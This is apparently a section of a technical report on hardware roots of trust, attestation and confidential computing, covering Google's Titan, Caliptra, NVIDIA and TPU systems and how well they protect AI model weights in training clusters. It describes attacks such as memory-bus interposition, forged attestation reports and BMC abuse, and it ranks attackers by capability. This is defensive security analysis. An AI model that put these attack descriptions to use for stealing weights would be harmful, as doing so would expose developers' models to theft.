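Each production machine at Google has a machine credential, which consists of a key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine without a usable credential is cut off from the rest of the fleet. Google encrypts the credential so that a machine can use it only after booting the expected software. Google Cloud calls the result a sealed credential and describes how a machine gets one:

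1. Google's management system starts a software update on the machine and tells the credential service which versions it intends the machine to run.
2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan for a sealing key tied to a policy that requires those versions.
3. The service confirms that the policy matches the intended versions and issues a new machine credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine stores it on disk.
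5. At each later boot, every layer of software measures the next. Titan makes the credential available only if all the measurements satisfy the policy.

Suppose the policy requires a kernel with the hash `31d0`, and an intruder replaces it with one whose hash is `88fe`. The altered kernel may start, but Titan will not decrypt the credential, so the machine cannot authenticate to other machines and receives no work until Google's automated repair system has fixed it. The intruder also cannot copy the encrypted credential to another machine and decrypt it there, because each Titan has different keys.

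The protection is weaker once a machine has booted correctly, because an intruder who then takes over the operating system can use the credential and may be able to copy it. A physical attacker could also try to read the decrypted credential from the wires between Titan and the CPU, an attack Google includes in its threat model.

#### How this differs from checking a signed report

Titan lets a machine use its sealed credential only if the machine's measurements meet the policy. Google calls this implicit attestation, because other machines can infer from the use of the credential that the policy was met, without seeing the measurements. With a signed report, the remote verifier, rather than Titan, compares the measurements with the policy.

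Google also uses signed reports. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains how Google's job scheduler checks servers with several roots of trust, such as one for the CPU and another for a network card. On the TPU 8t, for example, the CPU's measurements are not enough because the network cards can move data out of TPU memory without involving the host CPU. Malicious firmware on a card could therefore copy model weights while the CPU's measurements still matched the expected values.

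The scheduler sends a nonce to each root of trust through an intermediary such as the BMC. It compares the signed replies with a policy that lists each root of trust's hardware identity, firmware version, location in the machine and expected measurements. Google signs the policy and stores it on the machine it describes, so the scheduler can still check the machine if a central database is down. Each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke, which prevents an intruder from substituting an older policy.

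| | Sealed credential | Signed report |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements? | The machine's own Titan | A remote verifier |
| When? | At boot | Whenever the verifier asks |
| What does the other party learn? | That the machine met Google's policy | The measurements themselves |
| How does Google require new software? | It issues a new credential and revokes the old one | It signs a new policy and revokes the old one |

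A sealed credential is convenient inside one company because thousands of services can rely on an ordinary certificate check without knowing anything about firmware. It is much less useful to an outsider, who learns only that the machine satisfied a policy that Google wrote and could change.

Google writes that most attestation failures come from faulty software releases, not attacks. Its systems automatically stop a release when failures rise and try to reinstall the software on affected machines. A machine receives no customer work until it passes attestation. This avoids the risk of operators restarting machines until a failure disappears. However, an attack could still go unnoticed among many harmless failures if Google repaired the machines without investigating.

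### Restoring trust after a bug in Titan

A serious bug in Titan's own firmware is harder to recover from, because an attacker who exploits it might read the secrets that Titan protects. Patching the firmware would not make those secrets safe again. Titan therefore gives each firmware version different keys.

When Titan starts, its bootloader checks the signature on the main firmware, reads the firmware's security version number and passes that number to the key-derivation hardware. Firmware with version X can obtain the keys for version X and every earlier version, but none for later versions. Google's description does not include a formula. A chain of hashes would have the required property:

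K(v − 1) = H(K(v))

Here K(v) is the key for version v, and H is a hash function. Firmware can calculate K(6) from K(7), but not K(7) from K(6).

Suppose version 6 has a severe bug and an attacker has copied every key that version 6 could obtain. Google releases version 7 and issues new machine credentials sealed with K(7). Version 7 can still decrypt the old data, but neither version 6 nor the attacker with the copied keys can decrypt the new credentials. If the attacker reinstalls version 6, the fleet no longer accepts the machine.

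This gives Google a form of rollback protection that does not depend on burning a fuse. The old firmware might still run, but it could not be used to join Google's network. Titan also includes its firmware version when it certifies its signatures, so old firmware cannot be passed off as new.

A flaw in the bootloader or the key-derivation hardware could defeat the scheme by giving old firmware the newer keys. Someone who stole Google's signing key could also defeat it by signing malicious firmware with a high version number and obtaining all the keys up to that number. Google keeps this key offline in a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs with them, and requires several people to approve its use.

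Google engineers Fenner and Andersen explain that standard TPMs could not restore trust after an arbitrarily severe bug in their own firmware, and that a later revision of the TPM 2.0 standard adds functions for doing so. Google contributed to that revision and uses the new functions on its latest Titan chips. Google has a practical reason to support the standard. In another talk, Fenner and Andersen say that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's proprietary interfaces, which makes it difficult for Google to adopt other manufacturers' hardware.

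#### How Google recognises a genuine Titan

All of this depends on Google being able to tell a real Titan from an imitation. Machines give each chip its identity in a locked room at a contractor's factory, with nobody present. The new chip generates its own secret with a random number generator and burns it into its fuses, so unlike with the H100's key, there are no other copies to destroy.

A second Titan, called a Scribe, signs a record containing the new chip's public key without receiving the chip's secret, and Google stores the record in a database. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who removed the Scribe from the room would not get the key. When a server later joins Google's network, Google checks its Titan's public key against the database, so a counterfeit would need an entry there as well as a plausible certificate.

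### Caliptra inside the chip

Like other external roots of trust, Titan is exposed to wire-splicing attacks between the flash and the processor. Caliptra removes this exposure by measuring the firmware from inside the processor's package.

CHIPS Alliance, which runs the Caliptra project, specifies that the surrounding chip must measure the code and settings it boots and pass the results to Caliptra. Caliptra stores the measurements and signs them with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip. In a splicing attack, Titan would receive a genuine image, but the measurement from inside the processor would match the malicious image. Google's management system could then refuse to admit the server.

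Google's Titanium architecture uses both Titan and Caliptra. Titan controls the flash, checks updates and helps repair damaged firmware, while Caliptra gives each chip package its own identity and measurements. Google also uses Caliptra to measure the settings that open debugging ports, so a chip left in a debugging state should fail attestation even if its firmware is correct.

Caliptra's designers wanted to replace a mix of incompatible root-of-trust designs. According to the Open Compute Project, security varied between chips, and server designers compensated with extra chips on the motherboard. Caliptra's specification, circuit design and firmware are all public. According to CHIPS Alliance, the project expects chip makers to use its reference code unmodified, and its four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

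Caliptra's design is open, but customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They cannot easily confirm that a finished chip contains the published circuits, and the manufacturer could connect a sound Caliptra block incorrectly to the rest of the chip.

#### What version 2 adds

Version 1 provided identity and measurement. Version 2 adds a larger subsystem that also handles firmware updates and recovery, so a chip maker does not have to design those functions separately. ABI Research lists several further additions:

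| Addition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | Protects signatures against future quantum computers |
| Ownership transfer | Lets an owner endorse the code that a device may run |
| Streaming boot | Helps a device recover by receiving firmware as it starts |
| L.O.C.K. | Manages encryption keys in layers |

The first addition is especially useful in hardware, because a chip may stay in service for many years and its ROM cannot change. Ownership transfer could give owners some of the control that NVIDIA's customers mostly lack, but only if the manufacturer enables it. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) announced the next release in October 2025 and emphasised better protection for stored data, which is likely to matter more for solid-state drives than for accelerators.

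It is unclear which AI accelerators contain Caliptra version 2. In its description of Titanium, last updated in September 2024, Google says that Caliptra is for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but names neither a TPU generation nor a Caliptra version. AMD has not named any Instinct accelerator that contains Caliptra. A buyer can therefore be sure that a new TPU or Instinct accelerator has version 2 only if the manufacturer confirms it for that model.

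### One company as designer, operator and verifier

For its own servers, Google signs Titan's firmware and the boot firmware that Titan checks, issues the machine credentials, writes the policies and runs the verifiers. If Google finds a flaw, it can write a fix, install it across its fleet and lock out machines that have not received it, without waiting for a supplier. An owner of NVIDIA hardware cannot do this, because only NVIDIA signs the firmware.

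A cloud customer, however, must trust Google's control instead of NVIDIA's. The clearest outside assessment comes from the security company NCC Group, which Google hired to review Private AI Compute. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe about 100 person-days of work, which included reviewing the system's architecture and its TPU platform. They concluded that the design strongly protects data against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose it.

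Anderson and colleagues give the example of Borg Prime, a central system that checks each server's attestation and issues a signed token that other servers accept. Google could make Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server that secretly copied users' data. Google also designs and builds the TPUs, so it could add a hidden channel to the chips. The researchers consider this power unavoidable, because the chip that runs a model must process unencrypted data, and cryptographic methods that avoid this are far too slow for modern AI.

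Their review is good evidence about the design, but they did not inspect every component. They often relied on Google's explanations and demonstrations, and the AMD confidential computing platform was outside their scope.

The 8tx's protection depends partly on AMD's processor and firmware, so Google no longer controls every part of the chain. AMD says that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. A customer who distrusts Google might welcome a second company's involvement, but a flaw at either company could now weaken the system.

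### What TPU customers can verify

Customers who rent ordinary TPUs apparently cannot get hardware-signed evidence about them. According to Google's documentation, as reported by TechRadar, TPUs cannot currently be attached to Confidential VMs, Google's virtual machines for confidential computing. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the announcement of the 8tx. The documentation may predate the new system, or Google may offer the 8tx's protection in another form.

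| Service | Evidence available to a customer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TPUs | No documented attestation of the TPU |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential computing advertised, but no public attestation procedure known |
| Private AI Compute | Published hashes of server programs, and an outside audit |
| Confidential VM, CPU only | Report signed by a software TPM that Google manages, or by CPU hardware |
| Confidential VM with some NVIDIA GPUs | Signed evidence about both the CPU and the GPU |

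For CPUs, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* distinguishes the software TPM's reports, which cover the boot loader and kernel, from reports that the AMD Secure Processor signs. A customer who accepts the software TPM's report is still relying on Google, whereas the Secure Processor's signature comes from hardware that AMD designed.

Private AI Compute gives users published hashes of Google's application programs, not a signed report. The hashes do not prove which firmware a particular TPU server has loaded. Attestation rooted in Titan takes place between Google's own systems. In November 2025, Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

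Google already offers more verification for NVIDIA GPUs than for its TPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for sharing sensitive data, can have Intel's verifier check the environment before releasing encryption keys. The service supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The announcement does not mention TPUs.

Apple obtained stronger guarantees when it moved some of its AI services to Google's data centres in 2026. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware it uses and approves all the software itself. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so Google alone could not forge all the evidence. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential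 AI* that the two companies built an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders could inspect it.

Apple's system uses Titan with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, not TPUs. It shows that Google can accept outside checks on its servers, at least for a very large customer. Similar checks would be valuable for TPUs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including leading AI developers.

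The need will grow as TPUs move into other companies' buildings. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. These customers will control physical access, but Google will presumably continue to sign the TPU firmware. Before loading valuable weights, they should ask Google which chip signs the TPU's measurements, where to find the expected values, and whether they can run the verifier without Google.

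## How far this protects model weights in a training cluster

In a training cluster, roots of trust protect model weights mostly indirectly. They check the firmware of the chips that handle the weights, but they do not encrypt the weights or control who can read them. Someone with administrator rights on a server's operating system can usually copy a model without changing any firmware. Confidential computing partly prevents this. It already works for training within one eight-GPU Blackwell server, but it is poorly suited to large training runs because it blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use.

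### The weights' route through a training job

Suppose a developer is training a 70-billion-parameter model, with 140 GB of weights, on a cluster of eight-GPU HGX servers. The job has crashed and must restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training program's other data.

1. The checkpoint starts as a set of files on a storage server or on local drives.
2. Each server's CPU reads its part into system memory and decrypts it, if the developer encrypted it.
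3. The weights cross the PCIe connection to the GPUs.
4. The GPUs hold the weights in their own memory and update them at every training step.
5. GPUs in the same server exchange pieces of the weights, or updates to them, over NVLink.
6. GPUs in different servers exchange the same kinds of data over the cluster network. The network cards normally read GPU memory directly, without involving the CPU, a method that NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA.
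7. From time to time the job saves a new checkpoint, and the weights travel back through PCIe and system memory to storage.

The updates need protection too. Someone with an old checkpoint and a complete record of the later updates could work out the current weights.

| Location | What a root of trust can check | What protects the weights themselves in an ordinary cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Firmware of the drives or the storage server | Disk or file encryption, if the developer uses it |
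| System memory | BIOS and BMC firmware | Only the operating system's access controls |
| PCIe | Firmware of some PCIe switches | Nothing |
| GPU memory | GPU firmware | Only the access controls of the driver and operating system |
| NVLink | NVSwitch firmware | Nothing |
| Cluster network | Network card firmware | Network encryption, if the operator turns it on |

A root of trust can help protect the weights themselves only while they are in storage. A security chip can release a decryption key only if the server has booted approved software, as Titan does with Google's sealed credentials. This protection ends once the server has decrypted the weights.

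### Four attackers

The table below assumes an ordinary cluster, without confidential computing, whose operator regularly checks attestation reports.

| Attacker | Prevented | Only detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants firmware in the supply chain or during a repair | Unsigned firmware on chips that check signatures | Old signed releases, firmware signed with a stolen key, debug tokens, swapped devices | Firmware on parts without a root of trust, altered circuits |
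| A remote intruder with administrator rights on the BMC | Unsigned firmware, forged measurements | Downgrades, an unapproved operating system | Attacks on firmware while it runs, theft through the host operating system |
| An administrator of the host operating system | Unsigned firmware, forged measurements | Downgrades, changes to the boot software | Copying weights from files, system memory or GPU memory |
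| Someone with physical access to the buses | Unsigned firmware written straight to a flash chip | Swapped devices, some attacks that splice in a false firmware image | Recording weights as they cross the wires |

#### Firmware planted before delivery or during a repair

Roots of trust work best against supply-chain attackers. If someone in a warehouse writes malicious firmware to an H100's flash, the external root of trust (ERoT) and the GPU's own ROM should both reject it. Attestation can reveal subtler changes, such as an old firmware release or a debug token that a repair technician left installed. The operator should run attestation on delivery and after every repair, before the server receives any weights.

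Parts without a root of trust remain a weak point. Malicious firmware on a PCIe retimer, for example, might be able to copy weights on their way to a GPU, and no signed report would show it.

Attestation cannot reveal a change to the chip's circuits either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, warns that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. It recommends inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. In a cluster of thousands of GPUs, an operator could probably inspect only a sample this way.

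#### An intruder on the BMC

A BMC administrator cannot make an ERoT accept unsigned firmware, but there are easier ways to steal weights. Operators use the BMC to reinstall servers remotely, so an intruder can use it to start a server from a disk image they choose. UEFI Secure Boot limits the choice to signed operating systems, but an ordinary signed version of Linux can read any unencrypted local drives. Encrypted drives stay locked if the operator has tied the encryption key to the server's boot measurements.

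Restarting a server also interrupts the training job, which the operator would notice. A careful intruder would instead look for a way into the running system, either through a flaw in the HGX management controller on the GPU baseboard or through the host operating system. An intruder who gets into the host has the same powers as its administrator.

#### An administrator of the host

The roots of trust do almost nothing to protect the weights from an attacker with administrator access. This could be a dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or exploited a bug in the training software. The attacker can copy a checkpoint file. In normal operation, they can also read GPU memory over PCIe, and every firmware measurement will still match its expected value.

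### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing is designed mainly to keep out the host administrator. If the training job runs in a confidential virtual machine and the GPU is in confidential mode, the administrator should see only encrypted data and some metadata, such as the message sizes that Gu and colleagues recorded on the H100.

It does not keep out people who can log in to the virtual machine. Researchers often have such access, because they need to run and debug their own code on the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current systems also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to copy data out. Their draft would therefore allow only signed, tested code on these machines.

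Confidential computing also depends on the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's protected environment to isolate GPU memory and verify code, instead of doing this themselves. They prefer the approach of Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and does not have to trust the CPU.

Because of this dependence, recent flaws in AMD's processors could expose a training job's weights even if every GPU worked perfectly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack presented in a 2026 conference paper. It gave a malicious host full read and write access to the memory of confidential virtual machines, worked every time and needed no physical access. It could also forge the CPU's attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer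 Corruption Vulnerability* describes another flaw, which could let a malicious host corrupt data inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD has released mitigations for it.

#### Support for training on several GPUs

Training a large model takes many GPUs, and NVIDIA's support for this has changed with each generation.

| | Hopper | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | One in August 2025, eight by June 2026 | A whole rack advertised |
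| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Protection advertised |
| Direct transfers between GPUs and network cards | Blocked | Blocked | Unconfirmed |
| Public measurements of training speed | None known | One server | None known |

The Hopper details come from the release notes for NVIDIA's August 2025 software (NVIDIA, 2025). The eight-GPU mode, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches, works only on air-cooled HGX servers. Because NVLink is unencrypted in this mode, the operator still depends on the switches' roots of trust.

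Long training jobs can also crash in this mode. Each encrypted transfer between the CPU and a GPU uses up a number that the encryption must never repeat, and transfers fail when the numbers run out. Changing the encryption key would solve this, but the eight-GPU mode cannot change keys during a job, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine.

On Blackwell, the August 2025 software still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A benchmark from June 2026 ran all eight GPUs of a B200 server in confidential mode, with encrypted NVLink.

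In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack as its first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, including the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If it works as advertised, a training job could use up to 72 GPUs without any data having to leave the protected area.

#### What it costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid (June 2026) measured both inference and training in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same GPUs and disks, so the difference in speed should show how much confidential computing slows the workload. Most of their tests concern inference, where a well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its speed and poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%.

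Overhead was higher for training. The training tests used two custom models, a dense model with 41 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. The times below are presumably for one training step.

| Training run | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
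| Dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute all the extra time to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the GPUs' calculations ran at almost full speed. They say NVLink loses about 10% of its bandwidth when GPUs combine their results, but the speeds in their table imply losses of 16% and 13% for the two operations they tested.

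The headline overhead reported for training, 10% to 13%, leaves out the 8-bit run, where the overhead was 24%. That figure could matter to developers, who use 8-bit numbers to make training faster. But on this server the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even without confidential computing, which suggests that the software was not well tuned for 8-bit training. The 24% is therefore a weak guide to the overhead a developer would see with better-tuned software.

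Saving checkpoints also takes longer, because the weights must cross the encrypted PCIe path. The researchers measured about 10 GB/s per GPU in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without encryption. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a server that held the whole model would copy 17.5 GB from each GPU. If all eight GPUs could copy at once, this would take about two to five seconds instead of a third of a second. A full checkpoint contains several times more data than the weights alone, but the delay would still be tolerable for a job that saves one every hour.

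The researchers assumed the system was secure, and their benchmark did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology, but they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

#### The network between servers

The benchmark leaves out traffic between servers, which is its most important omission for large training runs. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data for another server must pass from the GPU through the CPU on each side. A typical 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB/s, about five times the fastest speed Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted PCIe path. A training run spread over thousands of GPUs would therefore probably slow by much more than 13%.

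The TDISP standard could solve this by bringing the GPU and the network card inside the protected area, where they could exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for their system. Until it is, a developer who wants confidential computing for a large run must accept a serious loss of speed or use it only for smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning a finished model on one server.

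### When the attacker can reach the wires

Someone who can attach equipment to an ordinary server's buses can record unencrypted weights from system memory, PCIe or NVLink. Confidential computing encrypts much of this traffic, but in October 2025 researchers demonstrated a serious weakness in its encryption of CPU memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device that records traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory. They built it for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Memory encryption on the Intel and AMD processors they studied is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same encrypted result repeatedly. They used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including one that Intel uses to certify attestation reports, which they took from a machine that Intel's attestation system still rated as fully up to date.

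#### A genuine GPU in the wrong machine

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign reports about a confidential virtual machine that did not exist. This also undermined attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. A customer normally relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to fetch a report from the attached GPU. If the CPU's report is false, the attacker can replace that software with a program that fetches the GPU report from somewhere else.

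Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection by presenting a GPU report from another computer as their own. They did not have to extract a GPU's key or defeat its root of trust, because the report was genuine but described a GPU that was not doing the customer's work. In a training cluster, a key server that accepted this evidence could send a model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

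Guarding the cluster's building does not fully prevent this attack, because an attacker could buy a server, extract its key elsewhere, and use the key to impersonate a machine in the cluster. The attacker would still need a network connection to the cluster's key server, but a remote intruder might already have one.

The remedy is a list of approved CPUs. If the key server accepts reports only from CPUs that the operator has installed, a key from any other server is useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services using confidential computing are introducing such lists or checking where the hardware is located. A list does not help if someone has attached a recording device to a listed server, so the operator also needs to control who can open those servers.

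#### How the manufacturers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to recent Xeon processors but maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged the issue and was preparing a public statement.

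The manufacturers' position is consistent with what they promised, since they designed these systems for data centres with their own guards. But it means a developer who rents servers has to trust the cloud provider's physical security, even when the provider advertises protection from its own administrators.

GPU memory is harder to tap. The B200's memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker cannot simply plug a device in between them. But the data there is probably unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but NVIDIA mentions encryption between a GPU and its memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a different Blackwell product whose memory is outside the GPU package. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted weights. This protection might include erasing the weights when the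 chip detects an attack.

### Acting on a failed check

Attestation protects the weights only if a server that fails it stops receiving them. If the verifier only logs the failure, a server with malicious firmware will keep receiving weights until somebody reads the log. The operator can enforce the result through the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers, or through a key server, which holds the keys to encrypted checkpoints.

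A key server gives stronger protection, because a machine that fails the check has only encrypted files:

1. The developer stores every checkpoint in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate, well-protected server.
2. When a job starts, each training server asks for the key. The key server replies with a fresh nonce.
3. The training server returns signed reports from its CPU, GPUs and other components, all containing that nonce.
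4. The key server compares the reports with its own list of approved devices, firmware versions and software.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the key so that only the approved software on that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing and alerts the operator.

A scheduler can keep work away from a server that fails its check, but if the checkpoint is unencrypted, an intruder on that server may be able to fetch it directly from storage. Neither scheduling nor encryption can take back weights that a server has already received. If a server fails a later check during a long job, the operator has to disconnect it from the network and assume that an attacker may have copied the weights.

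Enforcement can also stop training across the whole cluster if a faulty update makes every server fail the check, so staff will want an override. The override should require approval from at least two people, because otherwise an attacker with one administrator's password could bypass the whole system.

In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver refuses all work until the GPU is marked as ready. The attestation software can do this after a successful check, but a user can also do it manually without one. In developer mode, the GPU is marked as ready automatically, even though attestation would fail. The ready setting helps honest users avoid mistakes, but a remote key server cannot rely on it.

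#### Who enforces it in practice?

Google provides the clearest public example. Its machines receive no customer work until they pass attestation, and a machine that boots the wrong software cannot use its sealed credential to join the fleet. Google also lets customers of its Confidential Space service withhold encryption keys until Intel's verifier has checked the environment. The blockchain services that now check CPUs against a list before releasing secrets are a smaller example.

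Anthropic has published a reference design for confidential inference that covers how to protect both users' data and the model. The design shows that a leading AI developer takes the approach seriously, but it covers inference, not training, and its publication is not evidence that a working system exists.

None of these examples shows a developer withholding keys or work from NVIDIA servers that fail attestation during a large training run. Some developers may do so without announcing it, since they rarely publish details of their security. Customers and regulators can ask what happens to a server that fails, because a developer that says it uses attestation might release keys only to servers that pass, or might just log the results without reading them.

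### How much security the hardware can provide

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, offers a way to compare these protections with the attackers that a developer might face. The research organisation interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each for a more capable group of attackers. The levels include these hardware measures:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware measures |
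|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust that block malicious code |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Tracking of all network devices |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Careful choice of hardware suppliers, dedicated devices for weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output |
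| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key hardware, a completely isolated network |

RAND includes a root of trust at the lowest level, under general network security rather than the measures for protecting weights. This fits the analysis of the four attackers. A cluster without roots of trust would be easy to compromise permanently, but having them blocks few of the ways someone might steal a model.

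RAND addresses insiders at SL3, before it introduces confidential computing. Its main measures are to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to require everyone else to work through software that can't easily copy the weights. A developer worried about host administrators can start taking these measures with existing hardware, and they also guard against people who work inside the confidential virtual machine.

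RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND described it as "not production-ready". That judgement is now out of date for inference and single-server training, but it still seems right for training across many servers. The later attacks on Intel and AMD processors show that a developer should not rely on confidential computing alone, and RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4.

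RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which develops the framework's highest level in more detail. It requires each accelerator to have a built-in root of trust, control over access to its own memory, encrypted links to other accelerators, and tamper protection. Current products fall short of these requirements, and according to the draft, new hardware features take years to develop.

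Most AI companies are probably well below that level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, but notes that the companies do not publish this information.

One of the draft's strongest measures is to keep the weights in an isolated area and use hardware to limit how fast any data can leave. This does not depend on the accelerators. With a limit of 1 MB per second, for example, an attacker would need about 23 days to copy a 2 TB model, even with full control of every server inside. The limit works only if the useful output is much smaller than the model. It also makes training across several sites very difficult, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only on encrypted physical media.
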